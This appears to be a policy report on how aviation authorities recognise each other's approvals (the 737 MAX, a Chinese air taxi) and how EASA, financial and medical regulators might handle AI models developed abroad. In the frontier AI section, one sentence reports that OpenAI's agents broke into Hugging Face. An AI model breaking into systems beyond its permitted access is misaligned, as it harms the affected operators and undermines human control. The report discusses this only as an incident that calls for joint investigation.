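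After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA asked experts from nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU, China and Indonesia, to help review how it had certified the flight controls. The resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had spread its description of the MCAS software over several documents, many of them revised versions of papers for the older 737. FAA engineers who read them would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how much control it had over the aircraft. Boeing also gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late for the FAA to influence the design.

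The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, but the FAA even delegated the checking of MCAS safety documents that it had at first kept for itself. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45, including 24 engineers. The reviewers believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been involved.

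Boeing was also dishonest. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

EASA had validated the MAX too. It more likely missed the problem because it relied on the FAA, which didn't itself understand the software, than because the two authorities were moving towards less checking of each other's work. Aviation Today (2017) reported that their next set of procedures would allow more approvals "without technical involvement" by the second authority, but those procedures took effect only in 2018, too late to have affected EASA's review of the MAX.

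The system for sending out corrections worked quickly but did not prevent a second crash. Nine days after the first, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's trim system moved by itself, but the directive did not mention MCAS. The second crash followed four months later. This time, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March. Receiving authorities could do this because each country has the final say over the aircraft it registers.

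### The return to service and its consequences

EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again: the agency had to approve every design change itself, it had to carry out its own wider review, investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and pilots had to be properly trained. EASA's test pilots flew the aircraft in Canada in September 2020. The FAA had an independent board evaluate the new version of MCAS, and the board reported its findings in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

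The new software compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020 and EASA followed in January 2021. EASA also temporarily banned the autopilot for some precision landings and added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning. Canada adopted that procedure too. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

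Broderick reports in *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* that EASA also persuaded Boeing to make further improvements to the whole MAX family after the return to service, including a third source of data on the aircraft's angle. The FAA's approval of the MAX 10 triggered new safety requirements for the whole fleet, Ryan reports, but that came almost six years after the FAA had let the MAX fly again. A receiving authority can get a foreign manufacturer to change a design, but it may have to wait years.

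Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that EASA had been reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects but had "stopped this trend," The National reported. In September 2021 EASA added automatic stability systems, which include software like MCAS, to its list of safety concerns. Ky warned that closer scrutiny would delay some approvals, according to Travel Weekly. Two members of Congress complained that EASA was abandoning its established reliance on the FAA (AIN's *Dickson* (2021)).

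The written procedures have changed less than Ky's words suggest. The current version is still meant to reduce the second authority's involvement, and it has each authority record the hours it spends on validation so that they can measure the reduction. EASA now examines a few critical systems more closely but still relies on the FAA for most of the aircraft. That seems sensible, since EASA could not recheck a whole airliner without a staff nearly as large as the FAA's.

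The two authorities now work together better. In March 2026 EASA's current director, Florian Guillermet, told Reuters that they were working as "trustful partners" (Hepher and Plucinska). But if either loses confidence in the other's supervision of factories, it can still ask for consultations and, if they fail, suspend recognition after 30 days. After a panel tore off a MAX in flight in January 2024, EASA said it would do so if necessary, according to BusinessLIVE's *EU regulator raises fresh concern over Boeing safety approvals* (2024).

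Politics can also interfere. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian business jets unless Canada approved several American models.

### A Chinese air taxi looks for approval abroad

The EH216-S is a pilotless electric aircraft that carries two passengers. Its Chinese manufacturer, EHang, applied for a type certificate when no suitable standards existed anywhere. China's aviation authority accepted the application in January 2021, published special conditions for the aircraft in February 2022 and certified it in October 2023, after more than 40,000 test flights (CGTN (2023)). EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process* lists a production certificate in 2024 and the first certificates for operators in 2025.

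Even in China, these certificates have not led directly to normal air taxi service. EHang has made more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei, but in September 2026 a company executive still described them as groundwork for commercial operations (闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an "indefinite regulatory stall at home".

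The EH216-S has flown widely abroad but has little formal recognition there. It has made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, according to Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026), but a country can permit a test or demonstration flight without accepting the design. Sri Lanka approved tests in November 2026, and its aviation minister and his deputy were the first passengers (Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026)).

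No foreign authority had validated the EH216-S's type certificate by June 2026. That month Indonesia validated a larger aircraft from another Chinese company, AutoFlight. Gasgoo's *AutoFlight V2000CG receives world's first foreign airworthiness certificate for eVTOL* (2026) reports that this was the first such validation of any aircraft of this kind. News about the EH216-S since then has been about tests and plans.

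The lack of an agreed standard is probably a bigger reason than distrust of China's authority, though distrust may also play a part. When EASA validates a Boeing, it compares the design with rules that both sides know well. An authority that wanted to validate the EH216-S would first have to decide whether China's special conditions were strict enough, and then whether the aircraft met them. In December 2026 ICAO presented a non-binding statement in Bangkok that called for harmonised standards for air taxis (Xinhua's *Bangkok air mobility forum closes with global statement on air taxis, drones* (2026)).

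### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI is in a weaker position than the EH216-S, which at least has a type certificate from one country.

| | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The state of design, then each importing authority | Nobody has to approve it before release |
| Standard | Annex 8 and detailed national rules | No agreed standard |
| Changes | The authority or its delegates approve each one | The developer can make them at any time |
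| Use | Known, and every aircraft is on a register | Almost anything, often unknown to the developer |
| Defects | Reports go to the state of design, and directives come back | Some developers must report incidents, but nobody has to warn every country affected |
| Who can stop it | The state of registry can ground its aircraft | A regulator can restrict local use, but can't recall an open-weight model |

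Frontier AI has no recognised certifier. The American and British institutes that test frontier models don't issue certificates, and developers don't need the European Commission's approval before selling a model. As the main host of frontier AI, the United States is the obvious candidate for a "state of design". But it would have to accept duties to other countries, and its June order against Anthropic did almost the opposite.

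**AI has no agreed safety standard.** Engineers must show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is extremely improbable, which usually means it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to show anything similar for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that people will ask it to do. Aviation authorities can also check their standards against results. When the joint review team reported in 2019, airliners had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. AI has no comparable figure because nobody counts both accidents and uses.

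**AI models change more often than aircraft.** Boeing applied for certification of the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it almost five years later. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 just 84 days after Mythos 5. If approving a model took as long as certifying the MAX, most customers would have stopped using it by the time regulators approved it.

When the FAA issues a directive, it tells EASA how many affected aircraft there are worldwide. An AI developer can't give regulators a similar count of the products that contain its model. The American developer of the model in the European air traffic control assistant, for instance, may see only an account that sends many requests about weather and runways. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not see any requests at all.

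### What AI regulators could copy

The duty to warn other countries would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to certify the model first. A developer that found a dangerous flaw would tell its host government, which would pass the warning and any fix to regulators elsewhere. The developer would also need to know who uses the model in safety-critical products, so that warnings reach them. It could ask those customers to register, and promise to notify them before it changes or retires the version they use. The supplier of the air traffic control assistant could then warn EASA before an update. Developers might resist registration because a court could hold them responsible for a dangerous use they knew about.

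Regulators could also sort updates into routine ones and ones that need new tests. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a developer should not do the sorting alone. A fixed list of changes that require new tests, such as a new training run, new tools or weaker safeguards, would make it harder for a developer to call an update routine just to avoid testing.

The Commission could also adapt EASA's published list of safety concerns by announcing which capabilities it will always examine itself and accepting good outside tests for the rest. This would save work for both sides, but the Commission would need the developer to supply the model and the evidence.

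Regulators could also investigate incidents jointly. The 2019 review team spent two weeks reading certification documents held by Boeing. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission has had to rely largely on written answers from OpenAI. The US government could invite foreign experts to examine such an incident without signing a new treaty, but OpenAI would have to cooperate or be compelled by a court.

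Mutual recognition will be much harder to copy for AI. It requires a competent authority in the host country, a common standard and a reason for both sides to honor the agreement. In aviation that reason is trade, since Boeing wants to sell in Europe and Airbus in the United States. The EU has no frontier developer whose models need American approval, so it has less to offer in return. Countries with good testing teams could start by accepting each other's results in one field, such as cybersecurity.

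Open-weight models resemble aircraft in that a downloaded version stays the same until its user changes it, but nobody has to keep the model safe. If Boeing gave up a type certificate, the FAA would have to keep the design safe until another company took it over or the FAA revoked the certificate. No authority has that duty when a developer abandons an open-weight model.

Certifying a product that contains a model is more realistic than certifying the model itself. An authority can limit what the product does, require the supplier to keep one version of the model, and require new tests before the supplier switches to another. The authority still needs evidence about the model, which the supplier may be unable to get from a developer that never intended the model for aviation.

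## How can aviation authorities plan for AI developed elsewhere?

An aviation authority can approve some products that contain a foreign AI model, even if it knows little about how the developer made the model. The product has to do a narrow job, and people or other software must be able to catch its errors. EASA has a detailed framework for judging such products, but most of it is still a draft. It also suits companies that train their own models much better than companies that rent one.

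The framework is in two documents. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, covers more kinds of AI and higher degrees of automation than the notice does. The Concept Paper isn't binding, but it gives manufacturers an early idea of what EASA may later require.

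### Levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much of a decision they leave to people. The descriptions below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3. The examples are only illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts sensor data |
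| 1A | Helps a person notice or understand something | A summary of weather reports |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | A list of airports where a flight could divert |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards a person's goal, and the person can override it | An assistant that sends routine messages unless the controller stops it |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and the person can override it | An assistant that replans traffic together with a controller |
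| 3A | Makes decisions, while a person at a distance steps in when alerted | A drone whose remote pilot responds to alarms |
| 3B | Makes decisions with no person involved | A drone that flies unsupervised |

Most early applications will probably be at Level 1. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. AI may be technically able to work at those levels much sooner, so authorities should expect applications long before then.

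EASA also gives each AI system an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do, as it does for ordinary software, and asks for more evidence at higher levels. A weather summary and a collision warning could both leave the decision to a person, but an error in the warning could kill everyone on board.

Proposed Issue 3 would lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. EASA would never allow this for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is reasonable because refusing a useful system can also lead to deaths, but a supplier may struggle to prove the benefit before anyone has used the system. EASA therefore proposes "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to gather data.

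### Learning assurance

Engineers trace each part of ordinary aviation software to a written requirement. They can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote by hand. EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which is evidence that a company used suitable data and a sound training process, and that the model works on cases that weren't in its training data.

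Suppose a company builds a camera system that recognises runways. It would have to:

1. define the system's job and the conditions in which it must work;
2. collect and label images that represent those conditions, and keep the final test images separate from the training images;
3. train the model, record how it did so and check the results on new images;
4. convert the finished model to run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again in case the conversion has changed its answers;
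5. have the data and training checked independently, and test the whole system against its requirements.

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) draws the development process for machine learning as a W. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. The W adds a second V for data and training.

The conditions in the first step consist of an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) for the AI inside it. The camera system's operational domain might include landings by day and night, while its AI's ODD includes only daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. At night, the system would have to rely on other instruments. Engineers can't trace the AI's answer to a line of code, but they can check whether the AI was within its ODD when it gave that answer.

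Defining an ODD is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. If a company omits snow-covered runways from its ODD, it may build an unsafe system even if the data it collects is excellent.

EASA also wants AI to be explainable, but how much explanation it expects depends on the audience. A pilot needs a short reason at the right moment, such as "runway not visible". Engineers and accident investigators need technical records that would be useless in the cockpit.

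Human factors are the ways people use a system well or badly. People can trust AI too much or too little, and EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a controller with three seconds to check an AI suggestion may have no realistic chance of noticing an error.

Engineers use some AI tools to make decisions about safety, even though the tools never reach a cockpit or control tower. One is Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA may not require qualification, a formal demonstration that engineers can rely on the tool, if they fully and independently verify its results. If they act on the results without checking them, EASA requires qualification to a level that matches the risk.

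NPA 2025-07 is deliberately cautious. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. It would also bar certified systems from learning in operation, so a company would have to retrain its model offline and introduce each new version through a documented process.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that only people should make decisions, and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applied strictly, this would exclude every large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind most chatbots. Such an exclusion goes too far for LLM summaries that other software can check, but it is sensible for AI that acts before anyone can check it.

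### From Article 108 to an aviation rule

The *EU AI Act* requires high-risk AI to meet standards for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In aviation, these requirements apply mainly through aviation law. Article 108 requires the European Commission to "take into account" the requirements when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. This wording lets the Commission adapt them, for example by using aviation's existing approvals instead of creating new ones.

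The duty in Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on 16 June for a law that extends this duty, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date of its entry into force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* applies the duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, which cover pilots, flight operations, airports and air traffic controllers. The same law requires new AI rules for machinery by 2 August 2028 but sets no deadline for aviation.

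A requirement in the AI Act therefore reaches an aviation supplier in several stages:

1. EASA drafts a proposal and asks for comments.
2. It revises the draft, publishes technical specifications and recommends any changes to the law.
3. The Commission adopts the legal changes.
4. EASA and national authorities apply the rules to products and organisations.

NPA 2025-07 is the general part of the proposal. A second proposal will fit it into the rules for each area of aviation, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that may need changes.

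AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the second proposal in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had published neither that proposal nor its responses to comments on the first. The second proposal could easily slip into 2027, and binding rules for specific products are unlikely before 2028. The fully revised European Plan for Aviation Safety, which EASA expects to publish towards the end of 2026, should give a newer date.

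### The FAA, Britain and ICAO

Unlike EASA, which began with a general framework, the FAA began with individual applications. When a company proposes an unusual feature, the FAA can write an issue paper that sets out the problem and what the company must show. The FAA plans to develop broader standards from these cases. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that engineers train and then freeze from AI that continues to learn in service.

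The FAA's method may get a first product approved sooner. But issue papers often contain company secrets, so other authorities may learn little from them. European regulators would probably still examine an American product with an AI feature closely, because the technology is new.

Engineers from both sides of the Atlantic are writing a common standard for developing aviation products that use machine learning. They are working through two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, which call it ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. The group has concentrated first on models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. If both EASA and the FAA accept the standard, a manufacturer could prepare most of its evidence once. The standard would help less with a rented model, because the manufacturer did not do the development it describes.

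Britain left EASA after it left the EU, so neither Article 108 nor EASA's new rules will bind Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The authority's 2024 strategy applies the British government's general principles for AI, such as safety, transparency and accountability. These principles leave the authority freer to judge each case but give suppliers less detail to work from.

ICAO could eventually add AI to its minimum standards, which would give countries a common basis for accepting each other's approvals. It has no detailed standard for machine learning yet. EASA presented its framework to Asia-Pacific authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026, but said it wasn't suggesting they copy it unchanged.

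### Where a general-purpose model doesn't fit

A supplier that builds a product on a foreign general-purpose model usually lacks four things that EASA's framework takes for granted:

- **Training data.** The supplier can't show that the data represent aviation, or be sure that its test questions were not among them.
- **Development records.** It doesn't know what the developer tried during post-training or which internal tests the model failed.
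- **Control of updates.** The developer may change or retire the model before the supplier has finished testing it.
- **A guarantee of supply.** The developer, or its government, can cut off access.

The AI Act helps a little by requiring developers, under Article 53, to give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limits, including the type and origin of the training data. This information is a summary, so a supplier can't use it to check whether the data cover a particular airport's abbreviations.

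EASA has moved closer to accepting such models. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Proposed Issue 3 includes LLMs and would let companies use off-the-shelf models if they evaluate performance carefully and stay within strict limits on how critical the function can be. EASA took comments on Issue 3 until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

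EASA's framework covers AI with a specific job in a defined setting, and it includes LLMs as parts of such systems. EASA is not proposing to certify a model such as GPT-6 Astra for everything it can do. A supplier can therefore define an operational design domain (ODD) for its product even though the model inside has none.

A limit on criticality makes sense because testing alone can't prove that errors are extremely rare. A model with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without an error. To rule out an error rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly 3/*p* error-free tests, enough to bring this chance down to 5%.

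| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

A supplier could run 3,000 tests in a few days, but that is far too few to show that a system meets the airliner standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years of error-free operation. With ordinary aviation software, engineers can also examine the design and code, so they don't rely on testing alone. With a rented model, testing provides most of the evidence, so the supplier can justify only uses where an occasional error does little harm or another safeguard catches it.

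The Lufthansa Group presented an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant at a conference in August 2025, according to its agenda (EASA, 2025). A maintenance engineer can check a suggested fault against the aircraft manual before acting on it, which makes this a much easier case than AI that acts during a flight.

### The air traffic control assistant

The European supplier's assistant would be at Level 1A when it summarises weather reports and runway closures, and at Level 1B when it suggests wording for messages. Under EU rules, the air navigation service provider must notify its authority of a planned change to its operational systems. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval. A new version of the American model could count as another change.

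| Evidence | Who holds it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The American developer | A narrower use and tests on local data |
| Records of training and internal tests | The developer | The AI Act summary and an outside evaluator's report, though only in part |
| Accuracy at this job | The supplier, once it has run tests | Nothing, so the supplier must produce it and the authority should repeat a sample |
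| Reasons for an answer | Nobody has a full account | Links to the original notices and an independent check of the output |
| Version and planned updates | The developer | A fixed version, and contract terms that require notice |
| Use by controllers | The air navigation service provider | Simulator trials before approval, then monitoring |
| Security | The developer, data centre operator and supplier each hold part | Contract terms, and no connection from the assistant to other control systems |
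| Continued supply | Nobody can guarantee it | A non-AI fallback |

Narrowing the use makes most of the other evidence easier to get. The supplier could start with English-language closure notices for a few airports. Suggesting wording for controllers should come later, because a busy controller might read out a fluent sentence that names the wrong runway.

Closures are also easy to check automatically. Aviation notices carry standard codes, such as QMRLC for a closed runway. An ordinary program can find these codes and check that the summary gives the same runways and times. If anything is missing, the screen can show the original notice instead.

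Suppose a control centre receives 20 closures a day and the model leaves out one in 1,000, or about one every 50 days. If the checking program catches 99% of these omissions, one would get through about every 14 years. This assumes the model and the program fail independently, but a badly formatted notice could confuse both. The supplier should therefore test them together on the worst notices it can find.

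A controller's quick glance wouldn't count as full verification under EASA's test for tools. EASA also wrote the test for tools used inside approved organisations, so an assistant that controllers use during live operations would probably need its own assessment.

The supplier would need about 3,000 past closures to rule out an omission rate above one in 1,000. At 20 a day, that is five months of local records. These records should include cancelled notices, local abbreviations and notices that contradict each other. The authority should keep some cases secret, and the supplier will need new cases each time it fixes an error. The contract should also forbid the developer from training on the test data.

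The supplier should use a fixed version of the model, but the developer may retire it. If the supplier needs six weeks to test a replacement and the authority needs ten weeks to review it, the contract should require at least four months' notice before the developer retires a version. A large developer may refuse these terms to a small customer.

An open-weight model would let the supplier keep one version on its own servers, and could well be the better choice for a job as simple as summarising notices. The supplier would still lack the training data and would have to secure the servers itself.

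Contracts also need to settle who pays if the assistant contributes to an accident. Innaxis studied the certification of digital assistants with partners and input from EASA, and expected probabilistic predictions to require new liability models. However, a contract cannot override an order from the developer's government.

Before approval, the assistant could run for three months without showing its summaries to controllers. After approval, the provider should log each summary, the notices it was based on and the model version. The provider could also run the same 200 test cases every night to detect changes the developer hasn't announced. EASA expects organisations to set measurable performance indicators, and the authority should agree in advance which results would mean switching the assistant off.

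If the assistant is unavailable, controllers can fall back on reading the original reports and notices, as they do now. They need to practise this because people lose skills they stop using, and EASA's ethics guidance includes this risk of de-skilling. The provider must also keep enough staff on duty to work without the assistant. Otherwise, an interruption like the one in June 2026 would leave it with too few controllers on a Friday night.

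With these conditions, an authority could reasonably approve the closure summaries.

### Uses to refuse

An authority should still refuse to let a general-purpose model:

- send instructions to pilots without a controller's approval;
- detect or resolve conflicts between aircraft;
- replace the original safety information, so that controllers can't see what the summary left out;
- do any safety-related work if the developer can change the model without notice;
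- learn from live traffic while in use;
- do work that the staff on duty couldn't take over if it stopped.

Some kinds of AI could still be used for conflict detection. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 presentation by Waller, lists it among the uses of AI in air traffic management. A company that trains a specialised model for this job can document its data and control its updates. The supplier of a general-purpose model would be asking the authority to accept much weaker evidence for one of the most critical jobs in aviation.

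A supplier that has been refused could apply again if, for example, the developer agreed to open its training records to EASA and support one version for ten years. Better scores on general tests would not be enough, because they don't measure how the product performs in a control tower or what happens when it stops.

### Chatbots and cyberattacks

An authority can take as long as it needs to approve the assistant, because it can keep the assistant out of the control tower until it does so. It cannot control office chatbots or attackers in the same way.

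Staff at airlines, manufacturers and the authority can already use a chatbot to summarise an incident report or draft a maintenance procedure. If nobody checks the draft, a mistake can end up in an approved manual. A ban would be hard to enforce and would encourage staff to hide their chatbot use. It would be better to let them use approved services for drafts, require a named person to check safety-related text against the original sources, and keep confidential designs and incident reports out of public chatbots. Anyone who relies on a tool for a safety decision should apply EASA's test for qualification.

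Cyberattacks are more urgent. Attackers may have a new capability within months of its first appearance, and they don't need an authority's permission to use it. In September 2025, ransomware disrupted check-in software from Collins Aerospace at several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin, and staff had to check passengers in by hand. The attack didn't need frontier AI, but AI could make similar attacks cheaper and more frequent.

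The EU's aviation security rules (Part-IS) already require many organisations to manage information security risks and report serious incidents. Authorities elsewhere could impose similar duties. They should concentrate on software that many airports share, because one flaw could affect all of those airports at once.

### A plan for a small authority

In its September 2026 advice, EASA suggested five first steps for Asia-Pacific authorities: find out where AI is in use, create a contact point or expert group, ask applicants basic questions, hold early informal talks and share lessons with other authorities. An authority with about 50 staff and no AI specialist could turn these steps into the following plan, which adds dates and measures against cyberattacks to EASA's advice.

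| By | Action |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Name a lead for AI and a deputy, supported by staff from operations, cybersecurity and law. Ask airports, airlines and the air traffic control provider to install urgent updates and test their backups. |
| 31 March 2027 | List the AI that aviation organisations already use or plan to use, including chatbots at the authority. Publish short rules for office use. |
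| 30 June 2027 | Publish the questions that applicants must answer. Rehearse a cyberattack and the sudden loss of a foreign AI model, starting on a Friday evening. |
| 30 September 2027 | Agree with neighbouring authorities to share test cases, incident reports and specialists. |
| 31 December 2027 | Review EASA's progress on its second proposal. Decide which foreign approvals to accept and what to test locally. |
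| During 2028 | Consider a first Level 1 approval, after at least three months of shadow operation. |

Defences against cyberattacks come first because the authority can't choose when an attack happens. The questions for applicants can wait until June unless someone applies sooner. EASA's suggested questions cover what the system should and shouldn't do, who remains responsible for its decisions, which evidence covers unusual conditions, and how the operator would notice declining performance. For a product built on a foreign model, the authority should also ask who can change the model, how much notice they must give, and what happens if the model suddenly stops working.

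If EASA has already approved a product, a small authority should use that work and spend its own time on local differences. For example, the authority might learn little from European tests about how the assistant handles monsoon weather or the abbreviations local staff use in notices. Two or three people could collect a few hundred local cases and compare the assistant's answers with the originals. That would be enough to find common errors, but not to rule out rare ones.

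The authority will probably need outside help with cybersecurity and model testing. Several small authorities could share one specialist, or accept tests from a larger neighbour if they can see the questions and results. If nobody can assess a product's safety evidence, the authority should refuse the product for now and offer the supplier a shadow trial.

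## How do other sectoral authorities deal with AI built elsewhere?

Sectoral authorities outside aviation mostly regulate the service supplier or the finished product, and have little to do with the frontier model inside. Financial supervisors oversee a few technology companies that many banks use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In the EU, one country's vehicle authority can approve a driver-assistance system, and other countries can accept that approval. Vehicle approval has had the most visible effect on a foreign company so far, because Tesla changed its software to win over governments that had doubts about the first approval.

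### Finance: overseeing the supplier

Many banks rent computing from the same few cloud companies, so one failure could disrupt all of them at once. A supervisor with power only over banks would have to ask the banks about machines they don't run. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and Britain's critical third parties regime let supervisors question suppliers directly.

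DORA makes financial firms keep a register of their contracts for IT services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected these registers and used them to decide which suppliers were critical, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They considered how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers were, how much those customers relied on it and how easily they could replace it.

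In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as a mix of large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and financial technology specialists. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Each company has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand information, audit the company and inspect its premises. A company with a turnover of €100 billion that refused to cooperate could face a penalty of about €2.7 million a day for up to six months. A foreign supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation, or financial firms may no longer use its services. But the overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the company consents and the host country's authorities don't object.

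The overseer can recommend improvements but can't order them. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. That would be very disruptive for a bank that runs on one company's cloud, which makes the threat less credible. Staffing is also thin. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* expected about 30 supervisors at the European level, fewer than two for each company, though national authorities also contribute staff.

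Britain has designated only four companies as critical third parties: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have overseen them since 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can direct a designated company to act and, as a last resort, stop it from serving financial firms.

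The British regime took years to build. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) says a Bank of England committee had monitored the risk since 2017 and called for more direct oversight in 2021. Parliament passed the law in 2023. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no one until the Treasury named the first companies, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes. Each new designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

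Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the first list in the EU or Britain. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies. Google comes closest to an exception because its parent company owns Google DeepMind, but supervisors are concerned with Google Cloud's services to financial firms and have no general right to examine how Google DeepMind trains Gemini.

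Banks can also use AI models through a designated cloud company, since Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and Microsoft to OpenAI's. A supervisor could ask Amazon how it would keep a bank's service running if Claude became unavailable, but couldn't make Anthropic explain how it tested Claude. The EU could close this gap without a new law, because DORA's criteria also count suppliers that banks rely on indirectly. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Britain expects to make further designations.

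Claude Mythos posed a different problem, because it could help attackers who have no contract with any bank. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain hadn't designated any companies, and neither the British nor the EU regime gave supervisors a right to test the model. Supervisors had powers only over the possible victims, so they could ask banks how quickly they installed security updates and, in the EU, ask the designated cloud companies too.

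DORA also requires the most important financial firms to have testers attack their live systems, normally every three years. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, and they have good reason to now that a new cyberattack skill can spread in four to seven months.

Neither regime requires a supplier to get approval for an update. Supervisors therefore learn how a supplier manages changes in general, but may hear about a bad update only after it causes an incident. DORA is more useful against a sudden loss of supply, because it requires banks to prepare an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function.

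### Medicine: approving changes in advance

In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Its American maker, Caption Health, had included in its application an early version of what the FDA now calls a predetermined change control plan.

Device makers normally need a separate authorisation for each significant change, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. This suits a heart valve better than software that its maker wants to retrain several times a year. A maker can instead include a change control plan in its first application, describing the changes it expects to make. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce each covered change without a new application.

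The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes. For ultrasound software, one might be retraining on more patients and another might be support for a new probe.
- A protocol for making them. It covers which data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how users will hear about it.
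- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The last part matters because small losses can add up. Suppose a plan allows the share of heart problems a device detects to fall by up to one percentage point with each new version. A device that detected 90% at first could detect only 80% after ten updates, even though every update passed. The maker should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

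The FDA sees much more of the AI than a financial supervisor does, because the application has to include test results and describe the training data. It can reject the plan or approve only some of the changes. If a maker goes beyond its plan without a new authorisation, it cannot legally sell the changed device. The weak point is that the FDA does not check each covered update before it reaches patients, so it relies on the maker to run the tests honestly and hold back any update that fails.

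European rules are less developed. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale doesn't need another assessment for changes that its maker specified in advance and documented in the first assessment. Under EU medical device law, private organizations called notified bodies check higher-risk devices and significant changes to them. In 2023, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five principles for change control plans, but the principles are not law.

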